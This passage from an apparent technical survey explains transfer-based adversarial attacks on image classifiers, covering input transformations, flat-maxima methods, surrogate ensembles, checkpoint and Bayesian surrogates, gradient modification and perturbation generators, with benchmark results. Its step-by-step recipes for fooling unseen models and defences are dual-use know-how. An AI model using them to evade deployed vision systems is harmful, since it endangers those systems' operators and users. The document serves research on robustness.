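In the benchmark, TIM's average of 34% is barely above MI-FGSM's, but TIM does better against defences and worse against vision transformers. On the five defences it scores 38% against MI-FGSM's 32%, with most of the gain against DiffPure, which tries to remove the perturbation (from 13% to 32%). On the four vision transformers it scores 19% against MI-FGSM's 23%. A defence can probably remove fine noise more easily than a smooth pattern, but smoothness alone doesn't make a pattern effective against a transformer.

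#### Breaking the picture up

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) changes the image much more. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) starts from attention heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction. With earlier transformation attacks, the surrogate's heatmap for an adversarial example differed from the unseen model's. The team wanted the surrogate to use many different parts of the object during the attack, so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on the one part the surrogate normally relies on.

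BSR moves the surrogate's attention by rearranging the image, which keeps almost all the pixels. Covering part of the object would also move the attention, but the covered pixels would get no useful gradient. BSR cuts the image into a two-by-two grid, shuffles the four blocks, and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees. Any part that rotates out of the frame is lost, and zeros fill the gaps. Each step averages the gradients of 20 such images, so ten steps require 200 gradients.

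Inception v3 still classified about 87% of the rearranged images correctly, so BSR only loosely meets Lin and colleagues' condition for model augmentation, that the transformation should leave the loss almost unchanged. It still transfers far better than SIM, averaging 72% in the benchmark. VMI-FGSM uses about as many gradients and reaches 49%. The simple model from the start of the section would explain this gap if gradients from rearranged images are less correlated than those from noisy copies of one intact image, but the benchmark didn't measure the correlation.

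### Flat maxima

Averaging over nearby points also favours flat maxima, where the loss stays high at surrounding points, and some researchers think this is the real reason it works. The idea comes from training, where models whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly often generalise better.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) applies this idea to attacks. Moving from the surrogate to an unseen model changes the loss at every point. If an adversarial example sits on a narrow peak of the loss, even a small change in the model can leave it with a low loss, while an example on a broad peak can tolerate a larger change.

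In an invented example of the trade-off, the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of 10 that falls by 5 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of 8 that falls by 1. The unseen model has the same peaks, slightly shifted.

| Displacement | Loss at the narrow peak's old position | Loss at the broad peak's old position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 7.75 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |

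An ordinary iterative attack isn't steered towards the broad peak, because the narrow one gives a higher loss on the surrogate. The broad peak gives a higher loss on the unseen model only if the displacement exceeds 0.5. How flat a maximum should be therefore depends on how much the models differ, which the attacker doesn't know.

#### Searching for the worst neighbour

The reverse adversarial perturbation attack, RAP, looks for a perturbation that does well even at its weakest nearby point:

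$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(f(x + \delta + n),\, y).$$

The inner search looks for a small change $n$ that undoes as much of the attack as possible, hence "reverse". The outer search then improves $\delta$ with that change applied. In the example above, a search radius greater than 0.5 would lead RAP to the broad peak.

The nested search takes a lot of computation. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, ran RAP for 400 outer steps and added 10 inner steps to each one after the first 100. This took one gradient for each of the first 100 steps and 11 for each of the remaining 300, or 3,400 per image.

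#### Penalising steep slopes

Ge and colleagues proposed a cheaper attack, PGN, which penalises the size of the gradient (the name stands for penalising gradient norm). Near a flat maximum the loss changes slowly, so the gradient is small. At a random point $x'$ near the current adversarial example, PGN tries to increase

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\|_2.$$

To climb this, the attacker needs to know how the gradient's size changes from place to place, which involves second derivatives. Ge and colleagues avoided them with a standard approximation. Let $g'$ be the gradient at $x'$, and $g^*$ the gradient a short distance $\alpha$ away in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The difference $(g^* - g')/\alpha$ then estimates the second-derivative term, and the direction to follow becomes

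$$g' + \lambda\,\frac{g^* - g'}{\alpha} = (1-b)\,g' + b\,g^*, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}.$$

A plain average of the two gradients ($b = 0.5$) worked best. In a test on I-FGSM, the exact second derivatives raised average success on four unseen networks from 30% to 40%, but took nine times as long and used nearly five times as much memory. The approximation reached 39% in less than twice the original time, with no extra memory.

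The full attack repeats this at 20 random points per step and adds momentum, so ten steps require 400 gradient computations. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, PGN fooled three other ordinary networks 87% of the time and three adversarially trained ones 58% of the time. RAP's rates were 80% and 47%, and it used more than eight times as many gradients.

#### Whether flatness is the reason

Ge and colleagues assumed that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient in any given small neighbourhood around it tends to transfer better. Their evidence includes plots in which PGN's examples sit on broader peaks than those of other attacks, but each plot shows one image along only two random directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. A more useful test measured the effect of the penalty itself, which raised average success on seven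 unseen models by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM.

PGN, however, samples a large neighbourhood, with points up to 48 levels from the adversarial example, three times the budget. Success on ordinary networks peaked at that distance, and on adversarially trained ones it was still rising. Noise of up to 48 levels hides much of an image's fine detail, so PGN may transfer well because its gradients come from coarse features that remain visible through the noise, whether or not the final image sits on a flat peak. BSR's good results also support this explanation, since BSR doesn't explicitly search for a flat peak.

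The setting $b$ in PGN helps to separate the two accounts. At $b = 0$ the penalty disappears and PGN only averages gradients at random nearby points. Transfer improved as $b$ rose from 0 to 0.5, so the penalty, or at least the second gradient it brings in, helps beyond averaging alone. The comparison isn't quite even, because at $b = 0$ the second gradient has no effect on the step. A test with 40 random points and no penalty would show whether the extra 20 gradients are enough to explain the improvement.

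Even a flat maximum guarantees transfer only if the models are alike. In the two-peak example, both models had the same peaks in slightly different places. If the unseen model has no peak near the broad one, that peak's breadth does not help. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* proves an upper limit on how far a perturbation's transfer can fall short, and the limit depends on the discrepancy between the models as well as on flatness. Its attack therefore extends RAP to several diverse surrogates, each with its own reverse perturbation.

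RAP's benchmark results fit this view. It beats VMI-FGSM on the other convolutional networks, which are the most similar to the ResNet-50 surrogate, with 79% against 65%. It trails on the transformers, with 43% against 47%, and on the defences, with 38% against 41%. Searching for flat regions seems to help RAP transfer to similar models more than to dissimilar ones. PGN transfers better to the transformers, at 67%, but it also averages gradients over many noisy images, which RAP does not.

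MEF, short for maximin expected flatness, is the most successful of the flatness attacks in the benchmark, with an average of 76%. Like RAP, it uses an inner search to look for the neighbourhood where the loss is lowest and an outer search to raise the loss there. MEF approximates that neighbourhood by sampling, and it reuses the outer search's gradients in the inner one to save computation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) acknowledges that the theory linking flatness to transfer remains under-explored, as Ge and colleagues did for PGN, so the attacks' success can't be credited to flatness alone.

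### Combining noise and transformations

Random noise and random transformations appear to help in different ways. When Ge and colleagues combined PGN with DIM, average success on six unseen networks was 81%, compared with 73% for PGN alone and 47% for DIM alone. Adding random resizing to PGN requires no extra gradient computations, because PGN computes the gradients it already needs on the resized images.

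OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) makes this combination its main principle. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) sets out the procedure in a variant of the attack. At each step the attacker draws $N_e$ random offsets $n$ and, for each offset, $N_p$ random transformations $T$. With $z$ as the current adversarial image, the attack averages all the resulting gradients together with the ordinary one:

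$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\Big[\nabla_z L(f(z), y) + \sum_{n}\sum_{T} \nabla_z L\big(f(T(z + n)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The rest of the attack is familiar: OPS feeds the average into the momentum formula.

OPS fools the twelve other models in the benchmark 90% of the time on average, 14 points more than MEF. Its success rate on the transformers is 95%, compared with 12% for I-FGSM. Among the defences, it fools the adversarially trained model 61% of the time, far more often than most gradient-based attacks do, and DiffPure 89% of the time, while no other gradient-based or input-transformation attack in the benchmark exceeds 47%.

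These attacks all use the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so its gradients must contain enough information to fool transformers almost every time. I-FGSM's failure on transformers therefore comes largely from how it uses the surrogate, rather than from differences between the models. Overfitting would predict this, but the results would look the same if I-FGSM had never extracted the features the models share.

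### Counting gradients

The benchmark gives every untargeted attack about the same number of steps, but one step of OPS can require far more computation than one step of MI-FGSM. The success rates in the table are averages calculated from the results of Wang and colleagues. The gradient counts are calculated from each attack's published settings, with ten steps for every attack except FGSM and RAP. RAP's count uses the settings of Ge and colleagues. The benchmark's code sets its own sample numbers, so its gradient counts may differ.

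| Attack | Average over | Gradients per image | Convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | nothing | 1 | 45% | 16% | 29% | 29% |
| I-FGSM | nothing | 10 | 29% | 12% | 25% | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | past steps | 10 | 50% | 23% | 32% | 33% |
| TIM | shifted copies, by blurring | 10 | 48% | 19% | 38% | 34% |
| DIM | resized copies, one per step | 10 | 65% | 41% | 38% | 46% |
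| SIM | 5 scaled copies | 50 | 62% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| BSR | 20 rearranged copies | 200 | 94% | 77% | 54% | 72% |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 noisy neighbours | 210 | 65% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| PGN | 20 pairs of noisy neighbours | 400 | 87% | 67% | 58% | 68% |
| RAP | worst neighbour | 3,400 | 79% | 43% | 38% | 50% |
| MEF | worst surroundings | depends on samples | 94% | 82% | 60% | 76% |
| OPS | noisy, transformed copies | $10(N_eN_p+1)$ | 99% | 95% | 82% | 90% |

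With ten offsets and ten transformations, for instance, OPS would need 1,010 gradients per image, about a hundred times as many as MI-FGSM.

More computation sometimes helps, but it doesn't determine the ranking. DEM, also in the benchmark, averages several resized copies per step where DIM uses one, and it reaches 65% on the twelve models against DIM's 46%. But DIM beats SIM with a fifth as many gradients, and PGN beats RAP by 18 points with about an eighth as many.

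Running a plain attack for more steps, with the same total computation, probably wouldn't match these gains. In the earlier I-FGSM experiments, transfer levelled off or fell long before several hundred steps, at least for untargeted attacks. A direct control would compare BSR and PGN with MI-FGSM run for 200 or 400 steps, using a step size tuned for the longer run. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from averaging and how much from the extra gradients.

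Computing time hardly matters to an attacker with a few images. Ge and colleagues ran ten-step I-FGSM on 1,000 images in 52 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or about 5 milliseconds per gradient. At that rate, PGN takes about 2 seconds per image and RAP about 18. But PGN would need nearly a month on the same card to process ImageNet's training set of more than a million images.

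## Choosing, altering and combining surrogates

The remedies in the last section changed how the attack chooses each step but kept an ordinary network as the surrogate. Other remedies change the surrogate instead, often using plain I-FGSM as the attack. They also test the overfitting explanation, because if the same attack with the same number of steps transfers well from one surrogate and badly from another, the number of steps can't be the whole cause of poor transfer.

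### Attacking several networks at once

An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that fools several surrogates together, so a quirk of just one of them has less effect on the combined gradient. As Wang and colleagues recount, Liu and colleagues introduced the method by averaging the surrogates' probabilities, and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* added two versions that average their logits or their losses. With $N$ surrogates, where $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the correct label $y$ and $z_i$ is its list of logits, the attacker maximises one of these:

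$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big), \qquad -\log\,\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\Big)_y, \qquad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i.$$

The choice affects which surrogate has the most influence on the next step. Suppose there are two labels, and surrogate A still gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, while the attack has pushed surrogate B's probability down to 0.01. The table shows how strongly the combined loss responds to each surrogate's logit for the correct label.

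| What the attacker averages | Response to A (not yet fooled) | Response to B (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Logits | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Losses | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Averaging the surrogates' probabilities concentrates the attack on A, which it has not yet fooled. Averaging their losses gives B about ten times as much influence as A, even though the attack already fools B.

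The benchmark's ensemble attacks use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 as surrogates. Attacks on those four are white-box, so the averages below cover only the four transformers and the five defences.

| Attack | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone | 23% | 32% | 28% |
| Plain average of four networks | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| SVRE | 54% | 49% | 51% |
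| AdaEA | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| SMER | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| CWA | 40% | 46% | 43% |
| Ghost Networks | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| LGV | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| MBA | 71% | 57% | 63% |

Attacking four networks instead of one more than doubles the success rate on the transformers. The attack takes the same number of steps but computes four gradients per step. Among the defences, the success rate rises from 18% to 63% against HGD and from 59% to 94% against NRP, but by only 3 to 7 percentage points against the other three.

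SVRE, AdaEA and SMER combine the surrogates in more elaborate ways. SVRE corrects for the variance between their gradients, AdaEA adjusts their weights to reduce conflicts, and SMER learns the weights by reinforcement learning. On these nine models, all three are within a point of the plain average, although Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods beat equal weighting. CWA, which looks for flat regions where the surrogates' best perturbations lie close together, is nine points below the average.

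The last three attacks in the table make variants of a trained network. According to the benchmark, they too used all four surrogates, but Ghost Networks fooled Inception v3 only 52% of the time, and LGV fooled it 81% of the time. An attack with access to Inception v3's gradients should do better, so these two probably used variants of ResNet-50 alone.

### Many networks from one

Training several networks from scratch takes a lot of computation. LGV, short for large geometric vicinity, avoids most of it by continuing to train one finished network. The attacker trains a ResNet-50 for another 5 to 10 passes through the data at a constant, high learning rate, half the rate at which training normally begins. These large updates carry the weights away from the minimum where training ended. The attacker saves a copy of the network four times per pass. The attack is I-FGSM, except that each step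 uses the gradient of a different saved copy, picked at random. A step therefore takes no more computation than in an attack on one network.

*LGV* tested this on 2,000 ImageNet images and eight unseen networks, including a separately trained ResNet-50. The figures are averages over the eight.

| Surrogate | Transfer success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with random noise added to its weights | 31% |
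| One network with the average of the LGV copies' weights | 50% |
| The averaged network with random noise added to its weights | 56% |
| LGV copies, one per step | 71% |

Switching networks at every step could itself prevent an attack from overfitting to any one of them, so the 71% doesn't show that the steps were harmless. The averaged network is a cleaner test because it is a single fixed surrogate, and attacking it with ordinary I-FGSM still more than doubles transfer. If overfitting explains the ordinary network's 23%, then overfitting must depend on the network as well as on the steps.

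*LGV* attributes part of the gain to flatness in *weight space*, meaning that a network's loss hardly changes when its weights change slightly. Moving the weights a fixed distance in a random direction raised the averaged network's loss by 0.40 and the original network's by 6.67. LGV's perturbations also ended on broader peaks of the loss over images, which should help when the unseen model's peaks are shifted far enough, as in the two-peak example in the last section.

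Flatness alone is not enough for good transfer. The individual LGV copies were also flatter than the original network, but they transferred less well on their own. The directions in which the copies differ seem to matter too. Adding the differences between one network's copies to the averaged weights of an independently trained network gave transfer 8.6 points better than adding random noise. Some of what the copies capture is therefore not specific to the network they came from.

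#### Sampling from a distribution of weights

MBA, the More Bayesian Attack, replaces the fixed set of copies with a probability distribution. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, put a bell curve around each trained weight and draw new networks from the result at every attack step. Random changes can damage a network, so they first fine-tune the central weights $w$ to keep the training loss low even for the worst likely change $\Delta w$:

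$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\Delta w}\ L_{train}(w + \Delta w).$$

To a first approximation, the weight change of a given length that most increases the training loss points along the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. Each update then combines two gradients, using the same approximation that PGN applies to pixels. SWAG, a further refinement, uses the values each weight takes during fine-tuning to estimate how widely that weight should vary.

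Li, Guo and colleagues measured each stage on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of only 4 levels, and averaged the results over six unseen networks.

| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 31% | 43% |
| Random weights around it | 36% | 57% |
| Random weights after fine-tuning | 47% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning with SWAG | 51% | 83% |

The better surrogate raised FGSM's transfer by 20 points, even though FGSM takes only one step and so can't overfit through iteration. Part of the problem with an ordinary surrogate is therefore already present in its first gradient. I-FGSM gained 40 points, so iteration may make the problem worse.

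I-FGSM also beat FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-18, whereas in the benchmark it did worse. Here I-FGSM took 20 steps of one level each, which added up to five times the budget. This is consistent with the earlier argument that small steps put I-FGSM at a disadvantage in the benchmark.

The improvement was larger on ImageNet. With a budget of 8 levels and 50 steps, I-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ten unseen networks 28% of the time on average, compared with 72% for LGV and 91% for MBA.

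#### Saving copies during ordinary training

In 2025, Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, used copies saved during a network's original training. They argue that a network first learns patterns that any good classifier needs and later learns details of its own training images. To find copies from the right period, they compute

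$$\text{gap}_t = \text{training accuracy}_t - \text{validation accuracy}_t$$

for each checkpoint $t$, where validation accuracy comes from images outside the training set. They discard checkpoints that have reached less than 60% of the final validation accuracy and weight the rest by $e^{-\text{gap}_t}$. They then keep the highest-weighted ones until these make up 98% of the total weight, and average their gradients at every step.

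They ran ten-step I-FGSM with the usual budget of 16 levels on about 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18. The attack fooled four other convolutional networks 89% of the time, compared with 52% when it used an ensemble of two convolutional networks and two small vision transformers. The ensemble used only four gradients per step, but extra computation explains little of the difference, since attacking four randomly chosen checkpoints per step still succeeded 82% of the time. But against four unseen transformers, the ensemble did slightly better (38% against 33%), presumably because it included two transformers.

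### Variety and number

According to the simple model in the last section, averaging more gradients soon stops helping if they share the same quirks. The same should be true of surrogates, and the bound by Yao and colleagues also favours diversity. The checkpoint experiments allow a rough comparison between adding more checkpoints of the same architecture and adding a different architecture. Going from 4 to about 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints per step raised success on transformers from 27% to 33%. Adding checkpoints from a small vision transformer raised it to 62%, but raised success on convolutional networks only from 89% to 91%.

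In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Li, He and colleagues compared two ensembles of 40 surrogates each. The first, with ten trained networks for each of four architectures, fooled four unseen networks 98.2% of the time, up from 91.7% with one network per architecture. The second, made of 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18, reached 99.9%. These rates are all close to the maximum, so the ranking matters less than the small gain from 36 additional fully trained networks. AdaEA gained even less from the additional networks, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%.

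Adding surrogates can also make an attack worse. When Li, He and colleagues added the 40 checkpoints with the largest accuracy gaps to their ImageNet attack, transfer fell, so the quality of the surrogates matters too. Adding a second architecture doesn't always help either. When the team combined LGV copies of ResNet-18 with LGV copies of the small transformer, success on unseen transformers stayed at 29% and success on convolutional networks dropped from 85% to 72%.

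Variants of a single architecture can also provide variety. In a comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues, an ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet fooled seven unseen convolutional networks 47% of the time, while MBA reached 92% with ResNet-50 alone. Adding MobileNet to MBA raised this by one percentage point. In the benchmark, Ghost Networks makes its variants by applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and by disturbing skip connections. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to variants that are too alike. On this evidence, adding more surrogates of the same kind helps least, but it is unclear whether variety matters more than the quality of the surrogates.

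### Surrogates that stop training early

If some checkpoints are better surrogates than others, an attacker may need only one good checkpoint. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a checkpoint of a network after every training pass through CIFAR-10 and attacked each one separately. They measured transfer by how far the attack lowered the accuracy of unseen networks. 20-step I-FGSM lowered the average accuracy of five unseen networks to 25% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet-18, and to 3% when it was the best earlier checkpoint of the same network.

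In the first test, the best versions came from the 20th to 40th training passes, whereas the fully trained networks came from the 80th to 89th. For most attacks, the same version worked best against every network tested, so an attacker could find a good version without contacting the target.

"Fully trained" here means the version with the lowest loss on validation images. By the usual test, that network has not yet overfitted to its training data, but an earlier version makes a better surrogate. A model overfitting to its training images is therefore a different problem from a perturbation overfitting to a model, even if one sometimes makes the other worse.

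Momentum also seemed to matter less when the surrogate was better. With the fully trained ResNet-18, it reduced the unseen networks' average accuracy from 25% to 19%, but with the undertrained one, accuracy was about 3% with or without momentum. This is only weak evidence that momentum and undertraining correct the same fault, because accuracy of 3% could not fall much further.

The gains were less consistent on ImageNet. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under a momentum attack from 17% to 5%, but undertraining a MobileNetV2 surrogate made almost no difference.

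#### Testing why it works

*Going Further*, by Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, challenges a popular explanation for why attacks transfer better from an early version of a surrogate. The explanation is that networks learn robust features, which transfer well, before brittle, non-robust ones. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust features. If the explanation were right, longer training should have hurt the first surrogate and helped the second, but transfer from both peaked partway through training and then fell. An early version of an ordinary surrogate was also the best choice against both kinds of target.

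They found that when transfer peaked depended on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its current value at pass 50 and again at pass 100. Transfer to all nine unseen networks peaked between passes 51 and 55. When they moved the drop to pass 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. Without any drop, transfer levelled off without peaking.

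The network's loss in weight space also became much flatter just after each drop in the learning rate, then slowly sharper. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon compare training to crossing a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce from one side to the other, and after the drop they move down towards the floor. With more training, they fall into a deep, narrow hole, where the network's way of recognising images is too specific to transfer well.

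The timing shows only that flatness and transfer change together. A more direct test is to train for flatness. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Attacks made on surrogates trained with SAM transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones, and training didn't need to stop early. RFN, a version of SAM that searches an unusually large neighbourhood of weights, beat early stopping by up to 47 points. Surrogates trained with RFN classified ordinary images about as well as those with standard training, so their advantage doesn't come from higher accuracy.

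### A little robustness, but not too much

Adversarial training is usually a defence, but with small perturbations it also improves a surrogate. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates with perturbations of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training perturbations grew from zero, transfer to ordinary networks first rose and then fell.

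They explain this as a conflict between *smoothness* and *gradient similarity*. They measure smoothness by how sharply the surrogate's loss curves in the image direction where curvature is strongest. On a smooth surrogate the gradient changes direction slowly, so a direction that works at the clean image remains useful further away. Gradient similarity is the cosine between two models' gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call alignment. The larger the training perturbations, the smoother the surrogate became, but the less its gradients resembled those of an ordinary network.

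An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a peak. Suppose transfer depends on the alignment at the clean image multiplied by the share of that alignment that remains as the attack moves away from the image.

| Perturbations in surrogate training | Alignment at the clean image | Share that remains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
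| Large | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Small perturbations make the surrogate much smoother and only slightly less similar to the models that the attacker wants to fool. Large perturbations make it very smooth, but it no longer resembles those models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because perturbed images are unlike natural ones, so the surrogate in effect learns from different data than the unseen model. They tested this by training surrogates with four common techniques that also change the data. Mixup blends images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, Cutout covers part of an image, and label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. All four reduced gradient similarity and generally reduced transfer, with the worst surrogates coming from the techniques that produced the best classifiers.

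The team also proved a lower bound on the chance that a perturbation transfers. The bound depends on similarity $S$ through $\sqrt{2-2S}$, the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1. This distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular, and a larger distance weakens the guarantee. Because the bound uses the lowest similarity on any image, it is more useful as a reason to consider both properties than as a prediction of success rates.

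The conflict limits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler, smoother surrogates transfer better. It is also a reason to look for training methods that improve smoothness without changing the data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues combined the best method for smoothness, penalising large input gradients, with the best for similarity, SAM, and obtained better surrogates than existing methods did. They also warn that collecting LGV copies around an already good surrogate can reduce transfer.

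### Altering the gradient or the objective

An attacker who can't retrain the surrogate can still change how its gradient travels backwards from the loss to the image. The skip gradient method, SGM, does this for ResNets. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input, so $z_{i+1} = z_i + r_i(z_i)$, where the first term is the *skip connection*. In one dimension, the gradient through the whole network is a product of factors $1 + r_i'$. SGM takes three steps:

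1. Run the image through the network as usual.
2. On the way back, multiply each $r_i'$ by a number $\gamma$ below 1, so that more of the gradient comes through the skip connections.
3. Use the resulting gradient in an ordinary iterative attack.

If two blocks have $r' = 0.5$ and $r' = -1.5$, the true gradient is $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes $1.25 \times 0.25 \approx +0.31$, so the attack brightens a pixel it would otherwise have darkened.

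Linear backpropagation (LinBP) changes how gradients pass through ReLU, the activation function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The true gradient through a ReLU is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. LinBP leaves the forward pass unchanged but lets the gradient through in both cases, and in ResNets it rescales the gradient to keep the two branches of each block in proportion. It therefore keeps the contribution of a unit whose input is −0.1, which the true gradient would drop even though a similar unit in another network might have an input of +0.1.

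| Attack on ResNet-50 | Convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| MI-FGSM with SGM | 65% | 34% | 35% |
| MI-FGSM with LinBP | 72% | 31% | 33% |

These averages from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues exclude the surrogate. The gains are also clear without momentum. In *LGV*'s experiments, SGM raised I-FGSM's average from 23% to 39%, and in experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues, LinBP raised it from 28% to 53%.

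Neither method changes the surrogate's predictions or the number of steps. For very small changes to the input, the true gradient predicts the surrogate's loss most accurately, so a deliberately inaccurate gradient should be worse for fooling the surrogate. Yet attacks that use the inaccurate gradient transfer better, which suggests that part of the true gradient is specific to the surrogate, as it must be if the overfitting explanation is right.

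Combining remedies does not always improve transfer. Combining SGM with LGV lowered average success on the eight unseen networks from 71% to 66%, even though success on the two Inception networks rose. *LGV* suggests that SGM is a crude substitute for sampling nearby weights, which LGV already does directly.

The intermediate level attack, ILA, changes the attacker's objective instead of the gradient's path. It starts from a finished adversarial example $x'$ and looks at $F(x)$, the output of one of the surrogate's middle layers:

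1. Compute the change that the first attack caused in that layer, $d = F(x') - F(x)$.
2. Search within the same budget for a new perturbation $\delta$ that pushes the layer as far as possible in the same direction, by maximising $d \cdot (F(x+\delta) - F(x))$.

The first attack supplies the direction, and the second does not use the surrogate's final output. The best layer depends on the network. Miller and Vosoughi tried every layer and chose the fourth block for ResNet-18 but the ninth for GoogLeNet. In the ImageNet comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues, an extended version called ILA++ raised I-FGSM's average success from 28% to 63%.

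Miller and Vosoughi compared 20 steps of I-FGSM with ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA. With the fully trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, switching to ILA reduced the unseen networks' average accuracy from 25% to 12%. Both attacks used the same surrogate and the same total number of steps, so the difference came from the objective of the last ten steps. With the undertrained ResNet-18, average accuracy was about 3% with or without ILA.

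## Generators trained over a dataset

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. An attacker can instead train once on a large dataset to produce either a single perturbation that works on most of its images or a network that generates a perturbation for each image it receives. Both must work on images outside the dataset, so neither can depend on the details of one image. It is less clear whether this also helps against unseen models.

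### One perturbation for every image

A *universal perturbation* is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every image. It maximises the surrogate's average loss over a dataset $D$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(f_s(x+\delta),\,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A simple way to find a shared perturbation $\delta$ is to adapt I-FGSM. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of images, adds the current $\delta$ to all of them, averages their input gradients and updates $\delta$ with a small step along the sign of the average. If three images have gradients of +4, −3 and +2 at some pixel, the average is +1, so the step brightens that pixel in all three images, even though this lowers the loss on the second.

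Averaging gradients over images removes different parts of them than averaging over models does. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of four parts, one that depends only on the image, one only on the surrogate, one on both and one on neither.

| Part of the gradient | Useful on unseen models? | Universal perturbation | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all images and all models | yes | keeps it | keeps it |
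| Specific to the image, common to all models | yes | averages it out | keeps what it can infer from the image |
| Specific to the surrogate, common to all images | no | keeps it | keeps it |
| Specific to one image on the surrogate | no | averages it out | keeps what it can infer from the image |

A universal perturbation can't exploit a quirk that a model shows on only one image, such as the small hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's map of the anemone fish. But it also misses patterns that would fool every model on a particular image. A generator can recover some of those patterns because its output depends on the image. Both methods can still overfit to quirks that the surrogate shows on every image.

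### Training the generator

A generator is a network $G$ with weights $\theta$ that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The attacker chooses the weights to maximise the same average loss, but the perturbation now varies with the image:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L\big(f_s(x+\text{Clip}_\epsilon(G_\theta(x))),\,y\big)\,].$$

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *FACL-Attack*, trace this approach to GAP, short for generative adversarial perturbations, which appeared in 2018. GAP borrows from generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. In the attack, a surrogate that has already finished its training takes the discriminator's place. Training repeats five steps:

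1. Draw a batch of images from the dataset.
2. Run them through the generator to get one perturbation per image.
3. Clip the perturbations to the budget and add them to the images.
4. Run the results through the surrogate and compute the loss.
5. Send the gradient back through the surrogate to the pixels, then on through the generator to its weights, and update those weights. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

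The gradient in the last step is the same one I-FGSM uses, as far back as the pixels. I-FGSM changes the pixels directly, so each image gets its own solution, whereas generator training follows the gradient further back and changes weights that all the images share. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate and can attack a new image with one forward pass through the generator.

#### What it costs

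One pass of generator training over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images needs 1.28 million surrogate gradients. Ten-step I-FGSM would use as many on 128,000 images, and PGN, with its 400 gradients per image, on 3,200. At the 5 milliseconds per gradient in the timings by Ge and colleagues, computing the surrogate gradients for one pass takes a little under two hours. The generator's own computation adds to this, and training may need several passes. Training a generator therefore takes a lot of computation if the aim is to attack the 1,000 images of a typical experiment, but for a million images it takes much less than the other methods.

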